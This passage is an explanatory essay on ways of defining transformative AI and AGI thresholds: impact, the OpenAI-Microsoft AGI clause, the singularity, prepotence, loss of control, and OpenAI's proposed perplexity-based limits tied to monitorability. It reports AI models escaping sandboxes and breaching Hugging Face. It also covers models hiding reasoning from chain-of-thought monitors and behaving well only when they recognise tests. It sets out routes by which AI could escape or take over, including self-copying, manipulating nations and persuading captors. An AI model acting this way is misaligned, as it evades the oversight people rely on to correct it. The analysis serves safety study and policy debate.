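Change at every level has to be practically irreversible, meaning that once it has happened, no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. This can happen because people depend on a technology. Getting rid of electricity now would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life, since healthcare and trade rely on it. It can also happen because a technology changes incentives, as nuclear weapons did for any state considering a war with a great power. Irreversible changes needn't be dramatic or harmful.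 The QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor patented in 1878, is still standard although many people now think its layout is poor.

This criterion brings an impact definition close to a control definition, because both concern something that people can no longer undo. But people could still control each AI system and be unable to reverse the change to society. Engineers can switch off any one power station, for example, but no modern society could switch off all of them and keep functioning. Similarly, if hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on AI, every operator might have a working off switch but be unable to use it without serious harm.

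People can also lose control without any irreversible change. The OpenAI models that escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face's systems did things, for a time, that their developer had not authorised, but society did not change permanently as a result. Irreversibility is therefore a poor substitute for a test of control, though it identifies a kind of powerlessness that testing individual systems would miss.

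### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to tie commercial rights to a threshold. Over seven years, they moved from a capability definition to a financial test, then to a panel of experts, and finally to fixed dates.

Willison records that when Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public much later, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives had never wanted the AGI clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind on AI.

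The companies added the profit test of about $100 billion when they renegotiated in 2023, but accounts differ on whether OpenAI's systems must actually generate that profit or only be able to. The Information, in the passage that Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI needed systems with "the ability to generate" the money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the systems must actually generate it and also outperform people at most commercially valuable work. Futurism puts the sum at roughly $92 billion.

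Whether AI had to generate profits or only be able to generate them could have mattered a great deal. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual returns would probably have put AGI many years away. Under a test of ability, OpenAI could perhaps have used a convincing business forecast to argue much earlier that it had reached AGI.

Profit is a poor proxy for AGI, although it is easier to audit than intelligence is to measure. A company might make $100 billion from advertising around a mediocre chatbot, while another might build a system that could do any job, give it away and earn nothing. If five companies built equally good systems and competed on price, perhaps none of them would make $100 billion.

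The clause also gave the two companies opposing incentives in how they interpreted it. A declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology, although it had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism relays reporting that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer, but programming falls far short of most economically valuable work.

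In October 2025, the companies gave an independent panel the job of verifying declarations of AGI. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) listed no criteria for the panel to apply, so it is unclear whether the test for AGI changed. The agreement also made the panel's decision less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI, as did the exclusive role of its cloud service, Azure, in giving other companies' software access to OpenAI's models.

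In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. In April they announced new terms, under which Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and the total revenue that OpenAI shares with Microsoft is capped (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the wording that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported that it was gone.

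In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, so the term was central to the dispute. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks. The Information observed that AGI had been present throughout the trial but had hardly been discussed directly.

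Microsoft and OpenAI could replace an unworkable threshold with dates because they were protecting income and could bargain over how many years of it each would get. A government that wants to act before AI causes a disaster can't do this, because it has no way of knowing which date to set.

### Effects that arrive late

A more general problem with an impact definition is that a technology can affect the economy long after it becomes capable. Economists call inventions such as electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies, because they have many uses and keep improving. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that these technologies often raise productivity only after the early improvements are partly exhausted and people have made many complementary innovations. A model that reads medical scans better than a radiologist has little effect on national statistics until regulators approve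 it and hospitals buy it and reorganise their work around it.

The threshold also depends on factors outside the model. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of AI surveillance, which governments with enough money can already carry out widely. Whether it irreversibly strengthens authoritarian rule, however, depends more on politics than on technology. A threshold that depends on such factors suits a labour ministry, which has to respond to what happens to workers, but not a developer deciding whether to release a model.

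Confirming that the threshold has been crossed takes even longer, because an economist who applies Christiano's test has to wait four years to observe a four-year doubling and then show that AI caused it. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet happened. If so, someone who waited for the growth figures before trying to influence the outcome would have acted too late. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argues against relying on GDP, because people could lose their chance to reduce the risks from AI before growth accelerates.

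Defenders of the view can answer that the definition should refer to potential impact. Open Philanthropy meant its forecasts in roughly this way. It gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Muehlhauser explains that this meant a decent chance of developments in AI by then that would more or less lock in a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though the change itself could come later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define all three of their levels by potential, because nobody can be certain in advance what a technology will do. By this standard, the model in the sealed laboratory could be transformative as soon as it can do the work, even if no one outside has heard of it.

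Defining the threshold by potential impact largely solves the problem of lateness, but no statistical agency measures potential. Someone has to estimate which tasks the system could do, how much firms would save, how quickly they would reorganise, and what the displaced workers would do next. Two economists could agree on every test result for a model, yet one could predict growth of 5% and the other 30%, and nothing they could observe before its deployment would show who was right. Their estimates would also start from capability tests, which usually need the developer's cooperation, so the definition would lose much of the advantage of relying on public evidence.

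A definition based on "potential" can also cover too much. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their own time might already be able to transform policing or warfare if people used it more widely, which would mean that the narrow threshold had already been passed. Davidson's requirement that organisations could profitably hand over a task to AI within about a year is stricter and easier to check. Researchers could test it in a few firms, but such trials would not show what happens to wages, prices and growth when every firm hands over the task at once.

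## The view that the threshold is the loss of human control

People can usually correct a mistake with a technology. Regulators withdraw a drug that turns out to cause strokes, and engineers close a bridge that sways. A control definition places the threshold at the point where people can no longer do this with AI, because an error they could once have corrected may then be permanent.

The worry about losing control to machines is older than any of the current terms for it. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and would at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

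### The singularity, with and without loss of control

"Singularity" is the oldest of the terms that can include a loss of control, but several of its best-known users mean something else by it. By the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann was using the word for a point in accelerating progress beyond which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue. His usage describes a very large effect on society but does not involve a machine taking control.

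In 1965 another mathematician, I. J. Good, explained how people might lose control of machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

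According to Gizmodo, people who quote this passage almost always leave out the condition about docility. They also leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good's threshold is a capability, since a docile machine and a disobedient one would both be ultraintelligent. Control determines only whether crossing the threshold turns out well. The condition is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which works only if they can already trust its answers.

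In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence of such a machine, which is that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's singularity begins when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, and it continues as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The trigger is a capability, as in Good, but here the loss of control always follows. Besides computers, Vinge considered other possible triggers, including networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. If the first superhuman minds were enhanced people, everyone who had not been enhanced would lose control.

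Vinge gave two reasons why nobody could keep a superhuman machine contained. The first is a thought experiment about a prisoner locked in a house, whose captors think a million times more slowly. The prisoner gets a year of thinking time for every 32 seconds of the captors' time, and will eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happens to set them free. The second is that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them. The thought experiment assumes that the captors act on the advice. The twelve employees in the sealed laboratory could ignore everything their model wrote, but then the company would have little reason to run it.

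Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the term "singularity" in 2005, moved the emphasis to the pace of change. The first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, describes the singularity as a future period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) summarises his argument that information technology develops exponentially and at a predictable rate. This definition is based on impact, though it includes irreversibility. Kurzweil expected people and computers essentially to merge by about 2045, and people who have merged with machines have not obviously lost control to them.

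Economists use "singularity" in its mathematical sense, for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A simple model shows how this could happen to output. Suppose the growth rate rises as output rises:

growth rate = g × (Y / Y₀)^b

where Y is output, Y₀ is output today, g is today's growth rate, and b measures how strongly growth responds to output. If b is zero, growth is exponential and output stays finite for ever. If b is greater than zero, output reaches infinity after

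1 / (b × g)

years. With growth of 3% today and b equal to 1, that is 33 years away. With b equal to 0.5, it is 67 years away. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes a more elaborate model by David Roodman, whose median projection has world output reaching infinity in 2047. Nothing real can be infinite, so the date is best read as a sign that the historical pattern has to break before then. The model tracks output alone, and the same curve could describe a world in which people gave every order and one in which they gave none.

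The best-known recent use of "singularity" leaves out loss of control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. Despite the metaphor, Altman describes a calm transition in which people get used to each new wonder, progress is "one smooth curve", and living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". Altman measures the singularity by what AI can do and by what it does for science and the economy. He lists alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on what people really want, as a problem still to solve. Loss of control could therefore happen during Altman's singularity, but it does not determine whether the singularity has begun.

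In July 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face, Sam Altman said in an interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk posted much the same (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, disagreed. He holds that in a singularity, people would lose control of AI, and the AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. OpenAI's models had been working on a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Both sides could accept these facts and still disagree, because they define the singularity differently. Jackson's definition is a more useful threshold because an investigator can check whether a system chose its own goals and whether anyone could turn it off. Under Altman's definition, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, each new capability can count as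 another sign that the transformation has arrived, and it is hard to think of an event that would count against it.

### Prepotent AI

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave a reason to care about controlling a machine, whatever its purpose. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He warned that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its owners must be certain beforehand that they gave it the right purpose. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote this warning and define a kind of AI that would put all of humanity in the factory owner's position.

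"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the human habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is enormous and unstoppable.

"Enormous" means at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger treat this as roughly equivalent to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Taken literally, it is stricter, because Karnofsky's definition requires a change comparable to only one of those revolutions.

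"Unstoppable" means that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try. Redirecting the transformation does not count as stopping it, so self-replicating mining robots would still be prepotent if people could persuade them to spare the Amazon and dig up the Sahara instead.

Prepotent systems are therefore a subset of transformative ones. AI could take over most of the world's work and double output every three years without being prepotent, as long as people could still shut it down. The definition is stricter still because it assumes that everyone agrees to stop the system. Electricity is irreversible by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's standard but would probably not count as unstoppable, because humanity could give it up if everyone agreed to, even if the result were terrible.

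Prepotence does not require superintelligence. Critch and Krueger list three abilities, any one of which might be enough:

- An AI system could outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers, and then expand its activities until people could no more resist them than animals can resist human industry.
- It could copy itself and consume resources too quickly for civilisation to respond. A virus can kill a much more intelligent host in this way, because it only has to get past the immune system.
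- It could manipulate nations into giving up their resources. The paper points out that one man's speeches did much to bring about the Holocaust.

Prepotence also doesn't require a machine that pursues goals of its own. Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, regardless of who built them or whether they cooperate. Many fairly simple programs owned by rival companies could be prepotent together, even if none pursued anything beyond its own small task. Bostrom mostly assumes something like a rational agent when he argues that superintelligence would be unstoppable, and Critch and Krueger wanted a definition that would still apply if AI developed differently.

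An AI that did only good, such as ending hunger and restoring the world's forests, would also be prepotent if nobody could turn it off. The paper reserves the word "misaligned" for prepotent AI that makes the Earth unsurvivable for humans so, oddly, a system that kept everyone alive in misery would not be misaligned. The authors drew the line at survival because their subject was extinction, and they accept that a different line might suit other purposes.

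They still think that prepotent AI would probably be lethal unless people took great care. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. A large change to the planet made without regard for human needs would probably remove at least one of these conditions. This argument describes what would happen by default, but engineers do not pick systems at random. The paper leaves open how much care would be enough.

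### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo places the threshold at the "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This may come long before any AI system has political power. The philosopher Toby Ord had similarly suggested that, for existential risks in general, people should focus on the time when they can still act rather than the time when the disaster happens.

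Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors who do not believe in the danger will soon release their own. In the second, weak AI systems have spread through the economy and are making so much money that no government will slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, persuasion software has made politics so tribal that nobody can get people to listen to warnings about the risks, although AI is not very capable at anything else.

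No machine rules anyone in these examples, and in two of them no machine could. The systems in the second and third examples would not be prepotent either, because people could still stop them if they all agreed. Critch and Krueger ask what a united humanity could do, while Kokotajlo's threshold depends on what particular people with little money and many opponents can do. His definition is closer to how such disasters might come about, but it also makes the threshold depend on politics at least as much as on AI.

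It also means that the date differs from person to person, because it depends on what each can do to influence AI. A prime minister may still be able to change the course of AI years after a researcher no longer can. Kokotajlo defines the date for a particular "we", relative to the influence that group used to have. He adds that the group may lose this influence over several years, and that the loss may already have begun.

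Defining the threshold as the point of no return works well for planning. Someone deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate before working on AI safety needs to know when it will be too late to help, and neither a test score nor a growth rate gives that date directly. Kokotajlo admits that the point of no return is hard to measure, but prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. The definition leaves open whether that point would come before economic growth accelerates. It has an obvious drawback as a trigger for regulation, because an agency could do little once it had confirmed that the point had passed.

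### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) tries to identify uncontrollable systems by their properties before anyone loses control of them. He takes AGI to stand for autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three, at or above the level of the best human experts. At present, only people combine them.

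Aguirre worries much less about systems that don't combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. A small language model is general but does little on its own. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays brilliantly but can do nothing else. Systems with two of these properties carry more risk and need a major effort to manage. Aguirre doesn't want anyone to build systems with all three, at least until people know how to do so safely.

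Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because people choose how much of it to give a system. Aguirre includes it in the definition because a system that is competent at everything still needs people if it waits for instructions, but could replace them if it acts independently. Aguirre thinks that the independent system would be "inherently uncontrollable", since nobody can control what they can neither understand nor predict, and that it would have every incentive to improve itself.

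The unpredictability of a system is weak evidence that nobody can control it. The owner of a chess program cannot predict its moves but can still unplug it. The argument also requires that the system would foresee attempts to stop it and prevent them. High autonomy and intelligence make that more likely, but not certain. A system that had all three properties in Aguirre's definition of AGI and reliably shut down on request would be a counterexample to his claim that AGI is uncontrollable.

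Aguirre leaves room for this. His plan requires developers of the most capable systems to guarantee, before building them, that the systems are safe and controllable. Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm they cause even if they were not careless. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he explains that a guarantee consists of a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other dangerous industries already publish such figures.

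The probability of losing control would have to be very small. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping control on any given day, a company that runs one copy would expect to wait about 2,700 years for a failure. A company that runs a million copies would expect one every day, if the copies failed independently. It is harder to show that the probability is as low as claimed. Aguirre hopes to do this through formal verification, in which someone proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a human can shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to help extend it. Even then, a proof would cover only the property that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that the switch in the sealed laboratory cuts the power would not show that the employees would be willing to press it.

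### Four kinds of control

Others doubt that anyone could ever give such a guarantee. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He begins by asking what control would consist of, and imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
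| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having decided that a workout would be good for them |

Further down the table, the car is more helpful if it guesses correctly, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy thinks none of the options is good, because people can have control or safety but not both. People who keep explicit control can give ambiguous, contradictory or malicious orders, which a powerful machine would carry out. If they delegate control instead, they may be safe and happy, but they are no longer in charge.

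Yampolskiy also objects that the burden of proof is the wrong way round. Computer scientists usually check whether a problem can be solved before investing in it, but he could find no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, and those who thought it was had mostly offered opinions. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against the opposite mistake of assuming that a problem is impossible, which is a claim about every method anyone will ever think of. Yampolskiy accepts that some systems are fully controllable, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, but his argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

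Much depends on the word "fully". Drivers do not have full control of their cars, and parents do not have it over their children, but nobody says either group has lost control. In the gym example, most people would want to know whether the car turns round when the passenger objects. If it does, the passenger can take back the decision they let the car make. Being unable to do so is a more serious problem than an unwanted trip to the gym. A definition that required full control would already exclude most of the machines people use.

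Yampolskiy answers that small failures are tolerable in cars but not in a system that could end humanity. This is a reasonable standard for superintelligence. But if no superintelligence could ever meet it, then for superintelligence a control definition would cover the same systems as a capability definition, and regulators could test for superintelligence without testing for control. A separate control definition is useful only if some very capable systems are controllable and others are not.

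### An event, an ability or a missing assurance

People who define the threshold as loss of control can mean that humans have already lost control, that a system could take it, or that nobody can show that humans still have it.

The singularity in Jackson's sense and Kokotajlo's point of no return are events that each have a date, even if an imprecise one. Before then, the threshold has not been crossed, however dangerous the systems are.

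Prepotence is an ability. A system is prepotent if it would be unstoppable once deployed, so a model could qualify beforehand. AISafety.info also defines "uncontrollable AI" by what the system could do.

Aguirre's guarantee and Yampolskiy's complaint about the missing proof are both about assurance. On this version of the view, a system counts as over the threshold until its overseers have good evidence that they can control it. That evidence may be missing because the system is dangerous, or only because nobody has looked for it.

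| Case | Have people lost control? | Could the system take control? | Can overseers show that they have control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratory with a weak model and thorough tests | No | No | Yes |
| Sealed laboratory with the same model and no tests | No | No | No |
| Sealed laboratory with a model that could talk the staff out of cutting the power | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's models in the July 2026 breach | Yes, for a time | Not lastingly | No |

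The three versions are usually nested. A system that has taken control must have been able to, and nobody can show that they control a system that is able to take over. A rule about missing assurance therefore applies earliest and to the most systems, followed by a rule about capability and then a rule about events. Kokotajlo's examples are an exception, because people can lose their influence through politics without any system having been able to seize it.

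The versions also put the burden of proof on different people. If a rule covers systems that could take control, a regulator has to show that a particular model could, probably by relying on experiments that the developer ran. If it covers systems without assurance that they could not take control, the developer has to provide that assurance. This suits a regulator who knows much less than the company, but it is hard on the makers of harmless software. The untested model in the table would be over the threshold although it could not hurt anyone. Such a rule would need to exempt weak systems, most simply by applying only above a certain level of capability.

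### One model in two places

The main difficulty for all three versions is that control depends on who oversees a system and where. If the company with the sealed laboratory sold a copy of its model to a chain of clinics, where one overworked IT manager looked after it, the model could be below the threshold in the laboratory and above it in the clinics. The model could also cross the threshold without being changed if the best of the twelve employees resigned.

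Aguirre points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can remove most of its safety measures and generally do. Yampolskiy quotes a further argument that even if someone proved an AI program was safe, somebody else could copy it, remove whatever made it safe and distribute the result too widely for anyone to recall. Controlling one system is therefore never enough to control AI in general.

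Supporters of capability definitions leave control out partly because a developer cannot determine before release whether people will lose control of a system. One reply is to measure the system against all of humanity at once, as Critch and Krueger do, so that it makes no difference who owns it or how competent their IT manager is. At any given time, each system then either meets the definition or does not, but the threshold is very high. A model that escaped from the clinics and took several governments a year to remove would not be prepotent, because people did stop it.

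Another reply is to accept that control depends on circumstances and to regulate the circumstances too. The danger of a virus is a meaningful idea even though the same virus needs different precautions in a high-security laboratory and in a school. A regulator could approve a model for use in a particular place, under particular supervision, and require a new approval before anyone moved it. This works as long as the owner can keep hold of the model. If outsiders could steal the weights, it would make sense to judge the model by the least secure place it was likely to reach, which could be anywhere if the weights were published.

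Capability scores also depend on circumstances, as Astra's did on the software around it, but this only partly answers the objection. A tester can try a model in two setups and report both scores, but can't try it with every overseer it will ever have. Dependence on circumstances makes a control definition harder to apply, especially early, but it does not make the definition incoherent.

### Whether human control is worth keeping

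A control definition might also put the threshold in the wrong place, because human control is not always good. A dictator could have a police force of machines that obeyed every order, including orders to stop. The dictator would have complete control over them, so they would fall below the threshold on every version of the definition. Aguirre acknowledges that powerful AI could concentrate power in a few companies or in governments, and that most of humanity would then lose control whether or not the machines obeyed their owners. Yampolskiy makes the same point about ordinary users, some of whom will give malevolent orders.

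The definition can also count a good outcome as a disaster. A system that ended hunger and restored the forests would still be over the threshold if no future government could switch it off, even though many people might be glad that none could. In Vinge's best-case singularity, superhuman minds treat unaltered humans kindly and perhaps even let them believe they are still the masters. Those humans would have lost control without knowing it, so asking people whether they felt in control would not show whether the threshold had been crossed.

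Defenders of this view usually argue that a threshold can mark the point at which a choice becomes permanent without implying that the choice is bad. People who keep control of AI can still give it up later, but they may not be able to get it back once they do. Aguirre argues for waiting for this reason. He accepts that humanity might one day want systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, but only after humanity as a whole has deliberately decided to build them and people know enough to do it safely. He admits that waiting would delay cures for diseases.

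This defence is persuasive in the case of the benevolent machine, because people who wait could still build it later. It is much less persuasive in the case of the dictator. A government with tireless, incorruptible machines as enforcers might never fall. Its citizens would then have lost the ability to correct their mistakes as completely as if the machines had taken over, even though one person could still turn the machines off at any time.

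## The view that capability limits should depend on how well humans can monitor AI

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a level of capability that none of them would exceed until people got better at monitoring AI.

Monitorability is how well people can tell from outside what a model is doing and why. Suppose the company with the sealed laboratory wants to replace its model with a more capable one. A rule based on monitorability would require the company to show first that its twelve employees could still monitor the new model. If they couldn't, the company would have to wait, even if its current model had never misbehaved. Aguirre's demand for a guarantee is stricter, since people may be able to monitor a model without being able to prove that it is safe. The rule applies only above a certain level of capability, so it doesn't restrict the makers of weak software.

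### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques for building AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large amount of text. He wants developers to compare their progress by how well their models predict text, using a measure called perplexity. As a first step, he published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors the company's progress.

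Pachocki then proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit and milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is now the main way to check what the model is doing.

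Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to increase people's power and leave them in control of the future, and they cite this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the essay's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer that wants to pass a threshold must show that it has sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

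This goes further than OpenAI's position a year earlier. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) held that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, and said the whole field might need to slow down. A rule about deployment would let the company with the sealed laboratory train any model it kept inside, whereas a common limit would apply to the training itself.

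The limits have to apply to every developer because a company that pauses alone falls behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a training sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". If every developer would pause provided the others did too, but none wants to go first, an agreement could get them all to pause.

There is no such agreement yet, and OpenAI has left out most of what an agreement would need. Pachocki names a range of scores in which he expects new capabilities, but neither he nor Altman and Brockman propose a number for the first limit. Altman and Brockman also don't specify who would check that developers comply or what would happen to those that don't, and they leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People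 must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Downes is right that the essay does not yet require any developer to change anything. But a limit that changes over time can still restrain a developer, provided that someone else decides when it changes. The essay's first principle also raises a measurement problem, because it limits AI relative to people, while a perplexity score doesn't compare a model with anyone. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to which lead over human ability.

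### What log-perplexity measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, a tester takes a text that it has not seen in training and looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or simply "loss", is the average of minus the logarithm of those probabilities:

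log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the right ones. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how log-perplexity is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 50%, "like" 80% and "chocolate" 10%, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07. Giving "chocolate" 20% instead would lower it to 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. In the first case it is 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

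OpenAI uses a sample of its own source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The scores below are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Bits needed to store a token |
|---|---|---|---|
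| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | 1.01 to 0.98 |

The last column shows why Pachocki treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task. A good compression scheme gives shorter codes to likelier tokens, so better predictions let it store the same text in less space.

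Small differences per token compound over a file. Over 1,000 tokens, going from 0.91 to 0.76 means the model gives the actual text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high.

OpenAI's scores have also begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate. That would give rival companies little time to agree on a rule.

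The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the sample of unseen text was small, as OpenAI admits. Ord also objects that recent models get more training on code, which would improve their scores on source code in particular. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov tested a group of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of scores correlated strongly.

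### Why monitoring would get harder

Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 will be, and accepts that developers may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to want a general measure alongside specific tests, since a test for hacking would miss an ability nobody had thought of. But a general measure gives little guidance on where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If so, nobody can explain why 0.70 would be acceptable and 0.69 would not. Any limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but that is not a reason to go without one.

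Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing AI to get worse as scores improve. When a model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or another program can read this for signs that the model is cheating or pursuing something it was not asked to do. This method depends on the model needing to write out its reasoning, and a more capable model may solve the same problem without doing so, which would leave no steps to check.

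Models that predict text better also seem able to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a model's perplexity after its first stage of training correlates strongly with this ability in the finished model. Changes to a model's internal design can increase the ability further. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra fits the pattern, since it attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability partly to the model solving problems in fewer written steps. The correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the change, but it makes perplexity a more suitable basis for this rule than most measures of capability, because perplexity gives some warning of both new abilities and a loss of visible reasoning.

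Pachocki's other concern is that models will become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated. A model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test, and its good results would then be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. This is a problem for a conditional limit because people would rely on evaluations to show that monitoring had improved while models were getting better at recognising evaluations.

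### Comparing developers' scores

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit than it is.

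Suppose one laboratory's model reads a file as 1,000 tokens and scores 0.91, as GPT-4 did on OpenAI's sample. The total for the whole file is 910. Another laboratory's model predicts the file exactly as well, so its total is also 910, but it cuts the file into 1,300 tokens. Its score is

910 / 1,300 = 0.70

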